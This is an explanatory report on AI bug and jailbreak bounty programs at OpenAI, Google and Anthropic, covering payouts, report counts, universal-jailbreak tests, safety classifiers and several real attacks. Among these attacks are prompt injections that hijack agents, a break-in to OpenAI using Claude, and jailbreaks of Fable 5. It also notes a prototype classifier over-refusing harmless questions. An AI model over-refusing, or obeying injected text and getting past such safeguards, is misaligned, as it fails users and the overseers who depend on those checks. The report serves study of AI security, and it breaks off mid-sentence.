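# What AI bug and jailbreak bounty programs pay, and how many reports they receive

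## How AI bounty programs work and what their figures measure

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who privately report flaws that qualify under published rules. Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta run such programs for their ordinary software, and AI developers have since started their own. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, opened one in April 2023. Google began paying for flaws in its AI products the same year and created a separate program for them in October 2025. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs a bounty for security flaws and has run short programs that paid people for getting past its models' safeguards.

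These programs' figures are easy to misread. A headline figure of $100,000 may be a maximum that nobody has been paid. A count of 400 rewarded reports doesn't show how many flaws remain or how hard people looked for them.

### From report to payment

The company first publishes the program's scope, meaning the products that outsiders may test and the kinds of flaw it will pay for, along with the amounts it will pay. Most companies then hire a platform to receive the reports and handle the payments. OpenAI uses Bugcrowd and Anthropic uses HackerOne, while Google takes reports directly. According to *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026), the company sets the scope and the amounts, and the platform decides which researchers may take part and which submissions to pass on.

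Incoming reports are then triaged, or sorted into valid, duplicate, out of scope and false. A valid report is one that the company has reproduced and accepted as a flaw within its rules. A duplicate describes a flaw that someone else reported first, and usually earns nothing. Under the policy Anthropic posted on HackerOne in May 2026, researchers must supply a working proof of concept and steps to reproduce the flaw. Anthropic promises to acknowledge each report within three business days. It pays one bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause, and may close theoretical reports from scanners or AI tools as "Not Applicable".

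Google's security engineers rate each report for its quality and for the severity and impact of the flaw, according to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), a Google Research study of the company's own records. They pass any problems they find in a report to the product teams. Most reports lead to no product bug, and some lead to several.

The company then sets the award, the sum it actually pays. OpenAI (2023) tied awards to severity and impact when it launched its program. Google publishes a table of maximum rewards for each type of flaw, and its reviewers add bonuses or deduct penalties, for instance when an attack works only under narrow conditions.

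Outsiders see little of what researchers submit, so they mostly depend on the totals that a company releases to know how its program is doing. According to TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*, OpenAI's 2023 rules forbade researchers to publish what they had submitted, a condition that the bounty specialist Katie Moussouris called "shortsighted". Anthropic supports disclosure but asks researchers to wait for its written confirmation before publishing.

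### Flaws, injections and jailbreaks

A security flaw in an AI product is often the kind found in any website, such as a server error that shows one customer another customer's stored conversations. It may not involve the model.

Prompt injection requires an AI model. An attacker plants text where an AI system will read it, so that the system follows the attacker instead of its user. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* repeats two of Google's examples, in which planted text makes Google Home unlock a door or makes an assistant summarize all of someone's email and send the summary to the attacker.

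A jailbreak is an attack in which the user's input gets a model to produce content its safeguards should block, such as malicious code. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets past the safeguards on all or nearly all of a fixed set of forbidden questions. For example, the same wording might get answers to a whole list of questions about biological weapons. Wording that works on only one of them is an ordinary jailbreak.

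### Why ordinary bounties exclude jailbreaks

All three companies exclude jailbreaks from their standing security programs, but they give different reasons. OpenAI wrote in its 2023 rules, which TechTarget quoted, that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and that addressing them often takes substantial research. It asked people to report them through a separate form.

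SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quoted Google in 2025 as saying that it does not consider a reward program "the right format for addressing content-related issues", because the program exists to bring in security vulnerabilities and abuse issues. Google asks users to report bad content from inside the product, with details of the model and the context. It also excludes prompt injections, which looks odd beside the door-unlocking example. Google seems to pay when an attack changes or leaks a victim's data, but not when the only result is something the model said.

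Anthropic's 2026 policy describes a program for vulnerabilities in infrastructure and code. It excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and gives a separate email address for reporting them.

Google's reason is little more than that a security program is for security, while OpenAI argues that jailbreaks do not come in countable units and that nobody can fix them one at a time. Programs that pay for universal jailbreaks are a fair test of both of OpenAI's claims. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists two from Anthropic, one in August 2024 and one in May 2025 that was open for only about a week. Alongside the 2025 program, Anthropic published a form for submitting universal jailbreaks, which included a specific biological weapons question that the model had to answer for a submission to count as a success. This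 largely answers the first claim, because a fixed question gives a pass or a fail, and requiring one method that works across the board stops a researcher from claiming a separate payment for each rewording.

OpenAI has since set a similar rule for prompt injection. Under the safety bounty it launched in March (OpenAI, 2026), an injection must work at least 50% of the time to qualify, which gives reviewers a standard they can test even though models behave inconsistently. The program excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI said it periodically runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risk in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.

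The claim about fixing is more accurate, though flaws in ordinary software are not always fixed one by one either. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic said it was working on a broader repair for ways around the permission prompts in Claude Code, its programming agent. These security flaws were in scope, but Anthropic warned researchers that it would probably close reports as duplicates if the broader repair would cover them.

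OpenAI's argument applies to an open-ended public offer to buy every jailbreak, where reviewers would face endless variants with no clear way to tell which were new, but not to a narrow offer with a fixed test, which companies have continued to make. People can also win money for jailbreaks in contests. In October 2026 the security company Gray Swan relaunched one with $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak leading companies' models, according to Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

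Bounty totals normally don't include jailbreaks reported through a form or by email.

### Five figures that people confuse

The maximum reward is the most a program says it may pay for one report. The base reward is the amount set by the flaw's severity and the product affected, before multipliers and bonuses. News coverage of Google's 2025 launch used both figures. SecurityWeek's headline gave the top base reward of $20,000, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* gave the maximum with multipliers, $30,000, but wrongly called it a base reward in its opening. In November, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported OpenAI's current top figure of $172,000, which also includes bonuses.

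The average award is far lower than the maximum. In Google's main security program, which covers much more than AI, the maximum rose from $31,337 to $101,010 in July 2024. Wang and colleagues put the average payment per distinct bug at $1,507 before the rise and $4,175 after it. In both periods the maximum was more than twenty times the average.

The total paid is the average award multiplied by the number of awards, so it can grow because researchers found more flaws, the company raised its rates, or the company added products to the program.

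The fifth figure, the number of reports, is really four counts:

- **Received** reports include everything that arrives. Oyama and colleagues cite a 334% jump in Bugcrowd's queue over three weeks, part of a flood of low-quality and often AI-written submissions. A jump like that can happen without a single new flaw.
- **Valid** reports are those that survive triage. The share varies enormously with where one looks. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) analyzed 9,942 reports from HackerOne, of which 86% were valid, whereas most reports to Google come to nothing. A research collection is a poor guide to an incoming queue.
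- **Distinct** flaws are what remains after reviewers merge the duplicates.
- **Rewarded** reports are those that earned money. Infosecurity Magazine gave 409 as the number of vulnerabilities that OpenAI's security program had rewarded between April 2023 and March 2026. A valid duplicate would normally be missing from such a count, and so would a jailbreak.

### Why counts depend on effort

Suppose a product has 100 flaws, and each searcher has a 1% chance of finding any given flaw. The chance that all *n* searchers miss a given flaw is 0.99^n, so the expected number of distinct flaws found is 100 × (1 − 0.99^n). Each searcher finds and reports one flaw on average, so the expected number of reports is *n*. With 50 searchers, the company receives about 50 reports and learns of about 40 flaws. With 500, it receives about 500 reports and learns of about 99 flaws, so the number of reports rises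 tenfold even though the product has the same 100 flaws.

| Flaws in the product | Searchers | Expected reports | Distinct flaws found | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, equally easy to find | 50 | 50 | 39.5 | 10.5 |
| 100, equally easy to find | 500 | 500 | 99.3 | 400.7 |
| 40, equally easy to find | 500 | 200 | 39.7 | 160.3 |
| 100, half easy and half hard | 500 | 500 | 69.7 | 430.3 |

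A company that announces 40 distinct flaws could have 60 left to find, as in the first row, or almost none, as in the third. The number of duplicate reports differs greatly between those cases, so publishing it would help outsiders estimate how many flaws remain.

Even then the guess could be badly wrong, because some real flaws are harder to find than others. In the last row, each searcher has a 1.9% chance of finding each easy flaw and a 0.1% chance of finding each hard one. There are still 500 reports, and so many would be duplicates that the searchers would seem to have found nearly everything, but 30 flaws, all of them hard ones, would remain unfound.

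The model also assumes a fixed number of flaws, but real products gain new ones with each update. It further assumes that people report the flaws they find. Criminals do not, and researchers sometimes do not either. *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) cites a HackerOne survey of 1,698 top researchers, nearly a quarter of whom had kept a vulnerability to themselves because the company had no policy for receiving reports and they feared legal trouble.

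The number of people looking for flaws on Bugcrowd rose sharply in the spring of 2020, when the pandemic left many people with spare time, though the increase was smaller than the jump from 50 searchers to 500. Zrahia and colleagues, summarizing their study for CEPR, a network of economists, found that valid submissions rose greatly and that most of the increase was duplicates. A valid submission's chance of payment fell from slightly better than one in three in 2019 to one in six in 2020.

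### Whether higher rewards bring more reports

If the number of reports depends on effort, it matters whether higher rewards increase that effort. Economists measure how reports respond to rewards with an elasticity, the percentage change in reports divided by the percentage change in reward. Doubling the reward doubles the number of reports at an elasticity of 1, and increases it by about a fifth at an elasticity of 0.2.

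Sridhar and Ng produced the first published estimate, using HackerOne's records from August 2014 to January 2020. The records gave them over 3,800 monthly observations of programs that had received more than 50,000 valid reports in total. They related each program's monthly valid reports to the logarithm of its average bounty, controlling for the program's age, its industry, the company's revenue and public profile, how quickly it fixed flaws, and the number of new programs on the platform. Cause and effect could run either way for the last two, because a large number of reports can slow down repairs and a successful platform attracts new programs. They therefore used two-stage least squares, which replaces such a variable with the part of it that some other factor predicts. They predicted the number of new programs from data breaches in the news over the previous nine months, and current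 repair times from those three months earlier.

The estimated elasticity was between 0.1 and 0.2 at the median. The median program received four valid reports a month, so doubling its bounty would bring in roughly half a report more each month. Sridhar and Ng concluded that reputation, experience or altruism motivates most researchers more than money does. They thought their estimate was probably too low because they had no measure of severity. Severe flaws pay more and take longer to find, so a month with a high average bounty may be one with a few serious reports. The two-stage method does not correct this problem, because Sridhar and Ng applied it to new programs and repair times but not to the bounty.

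Wang and colleagues studied a cleaner case, in which Google roughly tripled the maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems in July 2024 and left the lowest tier unchanged. They compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after, counting only distinct vulnerabilities, 957 in all. Monthly finds rose by 37% and the average award by 177%, an elasticity of 0.21, close to the HackerOne estimate. Even this modest rise in finds is uncertain, because a test for a sudden jump in July found none clearly distinguishable from noise, and the overall increase disappeared when they left out flaws in Google's cloud products.

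Reports of top-tier flaws, however, rose from about one every three months to more than three a month, while two Google programs with unchanged reward tables saw no significant change. The estimated elasticity was 7.24, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.2 to 32 because there were so few cases before the reward increase. For reports that reviewers had marked as exceptional, the elasticity was 1.34, also with a wide interval. The number of newcomers per month stayed about the same, but veterans turned to the better-paid targets and a handful of very productive newcomers arrived. A higher maximum reward may therefore change the mix of reports much more than the total number.

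Both estimates come from ordinary software and predate 2025, when AI tools for finding and writing up flaws became common. Since then, several platforms have made it harder to take part by requiring deposits and proofs of concept and capping submissions. Oyama and colleagues modeled the effect of such rules when the bounty stays fixed. In their main example, these barriers cut the number of expert searchers from about 26 to about 9. Attackers don't use the platform, so the rules don't hinder them, and they find more of the severe flaws first. The company in the model has fewer reports to read but suffers more damage from break-ins.

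## OpenAI: rewards for security flaws, unsafe agent behavior and jailbreaks

OpenAI runs three bounties, each with its own rules and rewards. The oldest pays for security flaws. A newer safety bounty mostly covers agents, which are AI systems that do things on a user's behalf, such as browsing the web or sending email. The third is private and pays for universal jailbreaks that defeat the biology safeguards on OpenAI's models.

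| Bounty | Date | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|
| Security | April 2023 | $20,000 |
| Security | March 2025 | $100,000 |
| Security | November 2026 | $100,000 base, $172,000 with bonuses |
| Safety | March 2026 | $7,500 |
| Biology jailbreaks | July 2025 | $25,000 |
| Biology jailbreaks | July 2026 | $50,000 |

### The security bounty up to early 2026

OpenAI launched its bug bounty program in April 2023, offering $200 for low-severity findings and up to $20,000 for exceptional ones. According to *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty program’* (Pringle, 2023), hundreds of people signed up and found 14 flaws within about a day. Most awards were between $200 and $300, the largest was $6,500, and the average was $1,287.50. If that average covers all 14 flaws, OpenAI paid about $18,000 in total, less than the maximum reward for a single report, and more than a third of it went to one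 finding.

The program then slowed down. Abdullahi's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* reports that it had rewarded 209 submissions by March 2025, or about nine a month. At that rate, the first day brought in about six weeks' worth of flaws. One would expect such a burst when hundreds of people start testing an untested target at once and find the easiest flaws first.

That month OpenAI raised the maximum reward from $20,000 to $100,000. OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) reserved the new maximum for "exceptional and differentiated critical findings" and didn't mention any change to the rewards for lesser flaws. It also announced temporary bonuses for particular categories. Abdullahi reported that access-control flaws, which let people reach data or functions that should be closed to them, could earn $400 to $13,000 for a limited time.

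A year later, just after the safety bounty opened, Quinn of the news site DIGIT reported that the security program had rewarded 417 reports, with an average award of $590.95 over the previous three months. The program had therefore rewarded another 208 reports in a year, or about 17 a month, roughly twice the earlier rate.

The higher maximum may have attracted some of the extra reports, but in the same year OpenAI also released new products to test, and AI tools made flaws easier to find. The average award also gives little sign that researchers were reporting the exceptional flaws the $100,000 was meant for. It was less than half the first day's average, even though the maximum was five times as high.

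If the smallest award was still $200, the average of $590.95 also means that nobody received $100,000 in those three months. With one award that large, the average could be that low only if there were at least 255 others at the minimum, and the program rewarded only 208 reports in the whole year. If the average was typical of that year, OpenAI paid about $123,000 for all 208 reports, not much more than the $100,000 it was offering for a single report.

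These calculations are necessary because OpenAI's announcements of March 2025 and March 2026 omit the total paid, the largest award, and the number of reports and duplicates received.

### What a break-in earned

On July 25, 2026, three researchers at Hacktron, a small security company in India, got into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and, through those accounts, the company's internal code repositories. They describe the break-in in *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), a post signed with their online names, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob. To prove their access without reading anything sensitive, they used an employee's account to propose a harmless change to OpenAI's code.

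The researchers had combined two flaws, one in another company's forum software and one in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI fixed its flaw about 14 hours after the first report and later paid $6,500 for it, according to *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026). The payment was 6.5% of the maximum reward and equaled the largest award of the program's first day, more than three years earlier.

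OpenAI had some grounds for paying less than the maximum. It was paying for only half of the attack, and Kanchwala (2026) noted in *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* that the community forum where the researchers began was outside the bounty's scope. But the half OpenAI paid for was the more serious one for its users. Bradbury wrote that it exposed the ChatGPT accounts of a potentially large number of people who had logged in to the forum.

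The security company Parameter Labs also received a modest award, $5,000, for a flaw that let outsiders read private chats, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità*, an Italian news report from November 2026. The same article says a flaw that exposes users' messages could earn up to $100,000, and calls OpenAI's earlier rewards rather low compared with its competitors'. The two awards suggest that a researcher who got into private accounts should have expected thousands of dollars rather than tens of thousands, though two cases can't establish how OpenAI rated other flaws.

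Kanchwala, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the researchers spent less than $3,000 on Anthropic's Claude models, which left at least $3,500 to pay three people for their time. The researchers went from investigating the forum flaw to reaching OpenAI's code in less than 72 hours. Bradbury wrote that Claude Opus 4.8 found the forum flaw but couldn't turn it into a reliable attack, and that the newly released Opus 5 did so overnight.

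Report counts are hard to interpret because each new model can make a searcher more likely to find a given flaw. The same number of people can then send in more valid reports even if the product hasn't gotten worse.

Hacktron sells security tools, so the $6,500 was probably not its main return from the break-in. It also got press coverage, including CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). This fits Sridhar and Ng's conclusion that most researchers care about something other than the bounty.

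OpenAI would normally count the whole case as one rewarded report in its running total, the same as a $200 finding. It wouldn't count the forum flaw the researchers used to get in, because that flaw belonged to another company.

### The increase of November 2026

Seven weeks after Hacktron published its account, OpenAI raised its rewards for ordinary reports but left the maximum base reward at $100,000. The midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, according to Pogorelec. A critical flaw in a core product, such as ChatGPT or the coding agent Codex, can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000, or more if OpenAI also considers it exceptional.

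Bonuses account for about $72,000 of the headline figure of $172,000. Punto Informatico gives the example behind it:

- An exceptional flaw earns the full base reward of $100,000.
- The flaw is in a recently released feature, which multiplies the reward by 1.30 and makes it $130,000.
- The report is of high quality, for a further multiplier of 1.15, which brings it to $149,500.
- The researcher is in the top tier of OpenAI's loyalty program, which brings the total to $171,925. The article doesn't state this last multiplier, but the total implies that it is also 1.15.

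Very few people could meet all four conditions. Without a loyalty bonus, the same report would earn $149,500, or $115,000 if the flaw were also in an older feature. If the same multipliers apply to a critical flaw that is not exceptional, its maximum with bonuses is about $51,600, which is a more realistic ceiling for most skilled researchers than $172,000.

The bonuses also influence what researchers work on. The 30% premium for new features encourages them to test areas that fewer people have examined, and OpenAI plans short campaigns with separate bonus money for the same purpose. The quality bonus rewards reports that save OpenAI's engineers work. According to Pogorelec, OpenAI reasons that a reliable proof of concept isolates the bug and shows when an attacker can exploit it. The five loyalty tiers encourage researchers to return. At Google, experienced researchers quickly moved to better-paid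 targets after the 2024 increase, so paying more to keep such researchers seems sensible.

OpenAI applied the new ranges to reports still awaiting a decision. It also promised to pay the difference on awards from the previous 30 days, counting base and loyalty amounts. Hacktron's $6,500 award did not qualify because one of its researchers had announced it on September 18, more than six weeks before the change.

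The average award should now rise, but it is hard to predict by how much. If every award quadrupled, the average would go from $590.95 to about $2,400. But an average as low as $590.95 suggests that many awards were for low-severity flaws, which are not among the ranges OpenAI said it had raised. Punto Informatico lists only medium, high, critical and exceptional flaws as eligible for rewards. If OpenAI has stopped paying for low-severity flaws, the average will rise and fewer reports will earn rewards, even if researchers submit the same reports as before.

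OpenAI also finds flaws through work that its bounty figures don't count. In 2025 it hired the security company SpecterOps to run continuous simulated attacks on its systems. OpenAI's engineers now also use its own models to find vulnerabilities and test fixes, in an effort called Defense Factory. In November 2026 OpenAI said that researchers from the security company Cathedral would join its staff for a concentrated round of such testing. A falling bounty count could mean that these teams are fixing flaws before outsiders can report them, or that outside researchers have lost interest.

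### Paying for unsafe behavior

OpenAI's safety bounty, opened on March 25, 2026, covers harm that can occur without a conventional security flaw. It mainly covers prompt injection that makes a victim's agent do something harmful or leak the victim's private information. Reports of an agent performing a forbidden action on OpenAI's own website at scale also qualify. For other harmful actions by an agent, the researcher must show that the harm is plausible and material.

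OpenAI also pays for reports in two categories that have less to do with agents. One covers model outputs that reveal proprietary information related to the model's reasoning. The other covers ways around account controls, such as evading a ban or getting past the barriers against automated use. A flaw that gives a user unauthorized access to data belongs in the security bounty instead. The two bounties' teams sort reports together and can move them between the programs.

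The 50% rule for prompt injections doesn't apply to the other categories. OpenAI's announcement doesn't say how many attempts reviewers make, which matters for borderline cases. An injection that works 40% of the time has more than a one-in-three chance of succeeding in at least five of ten attempts.

The rule also excludes attacks that are dangerous in practice. If an injection works one time in five, an attacker who tries it on ten people's agents has an 89% chance of hijacking at least one (1 − 0.8^10). Sending the same text to thousands of people takes little extra effort. The number of injections that OpenAI rewards will therefore understate how many could hurt its users, even if researchers find and report them all.

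OpenAI's announcement gave no reward amounts, but Quinn reported a maximum of $7,500. According to SecurityWeek, a report must describe a severe, consistently reproducible problem and include clear recommendations for addressing it to earn the maximum. OpenAI sets the amount at its discretion. Quinn wrote that OpenAI had rewarded two reports within days of the launch, at an average of $500. The $1,000 total is too early and too small to judge the program by.

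This maximum is less than a thirteenth of the maximum for security flaws. The most a researcher can earn may therefore depend heavily on which program takes the report, even though it makes little difference to the victim whether an attacker read their messages through a flaw in OpenAI's code or by planting text that misled their agent. One possible reason for the gap is that a flaw in code usually has a definite fix, while training a model to resist one injection may leave it open to the next. OpenAI's rules seem to support this explanation, because they allow case-by-case rewards for problems outside the listed categories only when there is a direct path to user harm and a discrete step that would remedy it.

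### Bounties for biology jailbreaks

Both public programs exclude jailbreaks, but OpenAI makes an exception for biology, where dangerous help from a model could contribute to mass casualties. In its campaigns on ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025, it offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions in a fixed set.

Requiring an answer to all ten questions makes the test much harder to pass. A jailbreak with a 90% chance of working on each question would get through all ten only about 35% of the time if the questions were independent. The true figure would probably be higher, because a method that defeats a safeguard on one question will often defeat it on the next. A method that got nine answers would still miss the main prize, even though it would be a serious failure of the safeguards.

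OpenAI offered $25,000 again for GPT-5.5. On July 9, 2026, it turned that campaign into a standing private program and doubled the reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). The $50,000 reward applied to both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 until July 27, when testing of GPT-5.5 ended. OpenAI may also give smaller awards for partial wins, at its discretion, which gives people a reason to report methods that fall short of the full test.

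Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts must sign a non-disclosure agreement. There is a good argument for this secrecy, because a working universal jailbreak for biology could help someone cause great harm before OpenAI blocked it, and publishing the questions would show people what to ask. But the secrecy prevents outsiders from learning how well the safeguards worked.

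OpenAI didn't say in its July 2026 announcement how many people took part in the earlier campaigns or whether any of them won. It might have doubled the $25,000 reward because nobody had succeeded, or because someone had and it wanted more reports of the same kind. Even if nobody won, the strength of that evidence would depend on how many tried. If 100 equally capable teams had each made a serious attempt and failed, we could be 95% confident that such a team's chance of success was below about 3%. With only five teams, the chance could be as high as 45%.

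## Anthropic: universal-jailbreak bounties and the public security program

Anthropic has offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, half of OpenAI's current $50,000, but has published more about the results. For most of its tests, it has reported how long people spent attacking the safeguards and whether they succeeded, so outsiders can judge how strongly a failure to find a jailbreak suggests that the safeguards work.

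| Test | Maximum reward | Participants | Hours | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited bounty, announced August 2024 | $15,000 | 183 | over 3,000 | none |
| Public demonstration, February 2025 | $20,000 | 339 | about 3,700 | one, and one borderline |
| Invited bounty, May 2025 | $25,000 | – | – | – |
| Tests of new classifiers, reported 2026 | – | – | over 1,700 | none |
| Public cyberattack bounty, to June 2026 | – | – | about 1,000 | none |

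(Dashes mark figures missing from Anthropic's announcements.)

The tests target safety classifiers, separate models that screen what users write and what the main model answers, and block forbidden content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains how the company trains them. Anthropic writes a list of allowed and forbidden content, which permits a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas. Claude then generates many example conversations of both kinds. In an automated trial with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, 86% got past Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. But Anthropic already knew how to generate those attacks, and people can invent new ones.

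### The first bounty and the public demonstration

On August 8, 2024, Anthropic announced its first bounty for universal jailbreaks, which covered safeguards it had not yet released. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* mentions an existing invitation-only program that paid for safety problems in its released models. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) therefore slightly overstated the case when it reported that no tech company yet had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's output.

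Participants had to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to give detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, using a single jailbreak for all ten. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, or about 16 hours each, and none succeeded.

The classifiers in this test were a prototype, and Anthropic acknowledged that they refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run. The excessive refusals weaken the result, since a model that refused everything would also have passed. Anthropic then built a cheaper version that refused far less, but the first evidence it gave that this version was robust came from the automated trial.

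Anthropic then let the public try to jailbreak a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet online from February 3 to 10, 2025. The test had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. On the third day, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats with the model over about 3,700 combined hours. More people may have tried, because Anthropic's graph shows exactly 339 users passing the first level, which suggests that the count leaves out anyone who failed it.

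Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One used a universal jailbreak and won the $20,000. Another won the $10,000 for finishing first. Anthropic considered a third participant's jailbreak borderline universal, because it involved feeding the model parts of the last answer and needed substantial changes for some other questions. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes the four as teams and says two of them used several individual jailbreaks. Anthropic gave a combined $25,000 to the two who had won neither prize, which brought the total to $55,000, or about $15 per hour of all participants' combined time.

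If the demonstration had ended after five days, Anthropic could have reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak in that test either.

Chance alone could explain the difference between the two tests, so it doesn't show that the safeguards had become weaker. If each participant had a 1 in 339 chance of finding a universal jailbreak, a group of 183 working independently would still find none about 58% of the time, since (338/339)^183 ≈ 0.58. No successes among 183 people gives 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 1.6%, and a 1.6% rate would produce five or six winners among 339 on average.

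The tests also differed in ways that make direct comparison unreliable. The demonstration had fewer questions and an automated grader, which told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough to count. Anthropic pointed out that a real attacker would have to find this out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could investigate suspicious users and update its defenses. These differences made the demonstration easier than a real attack, although participants had only seven days and a real attacker would have no such limit.

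The grader also made some mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic found that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome on a second run, and it regraded the work of two people who had stopped one level short of the end.

### A higher reward and new classifiers

In May 2025 Anthropic raised the maximum reward to $25,000 and invited researchers to attack updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet before releasing them (Anthropic, 2025). The program closed on May 18, 2025, and four days later Anthropic moved its participants to a new bounty on Claude Opus 4. Some bounty listings incorrectly date the $25,000 offer to 2026.

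Anthropic gave less detail about these results than about those of the earlier tests. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its report on the safeguards for Opus 4, says that the bounty and other testing found "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks". Anthropic said it had found effective fixes, but didn't say how many of the jailbreaks were universal or what it had paid for them.

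According to the same report, Anthropic repairs a jailbreak by having a language model write many variations of the reported attack, then training a classifier on them. It aims to strengthen its defenses within days to weeks. This partly answers OpenAI's objection that nobody can fix jailbreaks one at a time, since one report can help block many related attacks. But Anthropic found that the method works less well against attacks unlike the reported one, so the repair is less complete than a typical software patch.

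In 2026 Anthropic described a new generation of classifiers. A first check that takes little compute monitors the main model's internal activity and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which evaluates the question and answer together. The finished system refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of real use, so blocking nearly everything can't explain its results, as it might have for the 2024 prototype.

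Red-teamers (testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses) made 198,000 attempts on the new system over more than 1,700 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. The lack of a universal jailbreak doesn't by itself show that the new classifiers are better than the old ones, because the 2025 demonstration produced one in 3,700 hours, and at that rate 1,700 hours would produce none about 63% of the time. Stronger evidence of improvement comes from tests with human attackers, where reading questions and answers together cut successful attempts by more than half.

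Anthropic also expressed the result as 0.005 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries, which is one vulnerability divided by 198,000 queries. The large denominator makes the testing look more thorough than it was. The red-teamers averaged about one query every 31 seconds, so many queries were probably small variations on the one before. The number of hours is a better measure of how hard people looked, though it doesn't account for their skill.

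### Bounties for Fable 5's cyberattack safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners. The earlier bounties had used questions about weapons, but the main concern this time was that people would use the model to attack computer systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes tests in which attackers had to get the model to carry out tasks such as exploiting a software flaw or developing ransomware. Anthropic chose tasks that its older models could usually complete, so that a failure would probably be due to the safeguards rather than a lack of ability.

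Gray Swan ran two competitions for Anthropic. The public one used an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. By June 5 it had drawn about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimated at roughly 1,000 hours of work. Two jailbreaks succeeded, each on one of the simpler tasks. The private competition used Fable 5 itself, and all 2,000 submissions failed.

Anthropic then began paying participants in the private competition by the hour to keep them engaged, because the task was so difficult. This shows a limit of using bounties to measure safeguards. A bounty pays nothing for a failed attempt, so skilled people will leave once they think they are unlikely to win. After that, a lack of successful reports is only weak evidence that the safeguards work.

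Participants couldn't use Fable 5 through its API, so they couldn't automate their attacks on a large scale. They also couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after the safeguards blocked them. Anthropic acknowledged that these restrictions, along with the private competition's short length and identity checks, limited its confidence in the results.

Professional testers outside the competitions got further. Within a few hours, the UK government's AI Security Institute had a jailbreak that got answers to individual questions about cyberattacks. About two days later, it could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it to complete a long task. The institute warned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models. Another tester, Trajectory Labs, got Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards to exploit a flaw in the Firefox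 browser, and needed five days to adapt its method to the launch version. Neither had found a universal jailbreak, so Anthropic could accurately report none while knowing that skilled people could get past some of the safeguards.

### The jailbreaks that surfaced elsewhere

Shortly after the launch, someone outside the bounty programs publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic disputed the claim, saying that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest was public information.

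In a second case, researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, three days after the launch. The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone.

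Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse its decision, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 was available to the public again the next day, 19 days after the shutdown, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026).

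In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and argued that it did not justify recalling the model. The company later said that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon researchers' method in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests.

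If Anthropic's description is right, the method would have earned nothing under a bounty that paid only for universal jailbreaks, yet it led to a worldwide shutdown. The government's response caused the damage, not any known attack using the method. On June 30 Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, though it had said earlier that month that someone would probably find one eventually.

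Anthropic has since opened a HackerOne program for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, but its announcement gave no reward amounts. At about the same time, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating such jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on four things:

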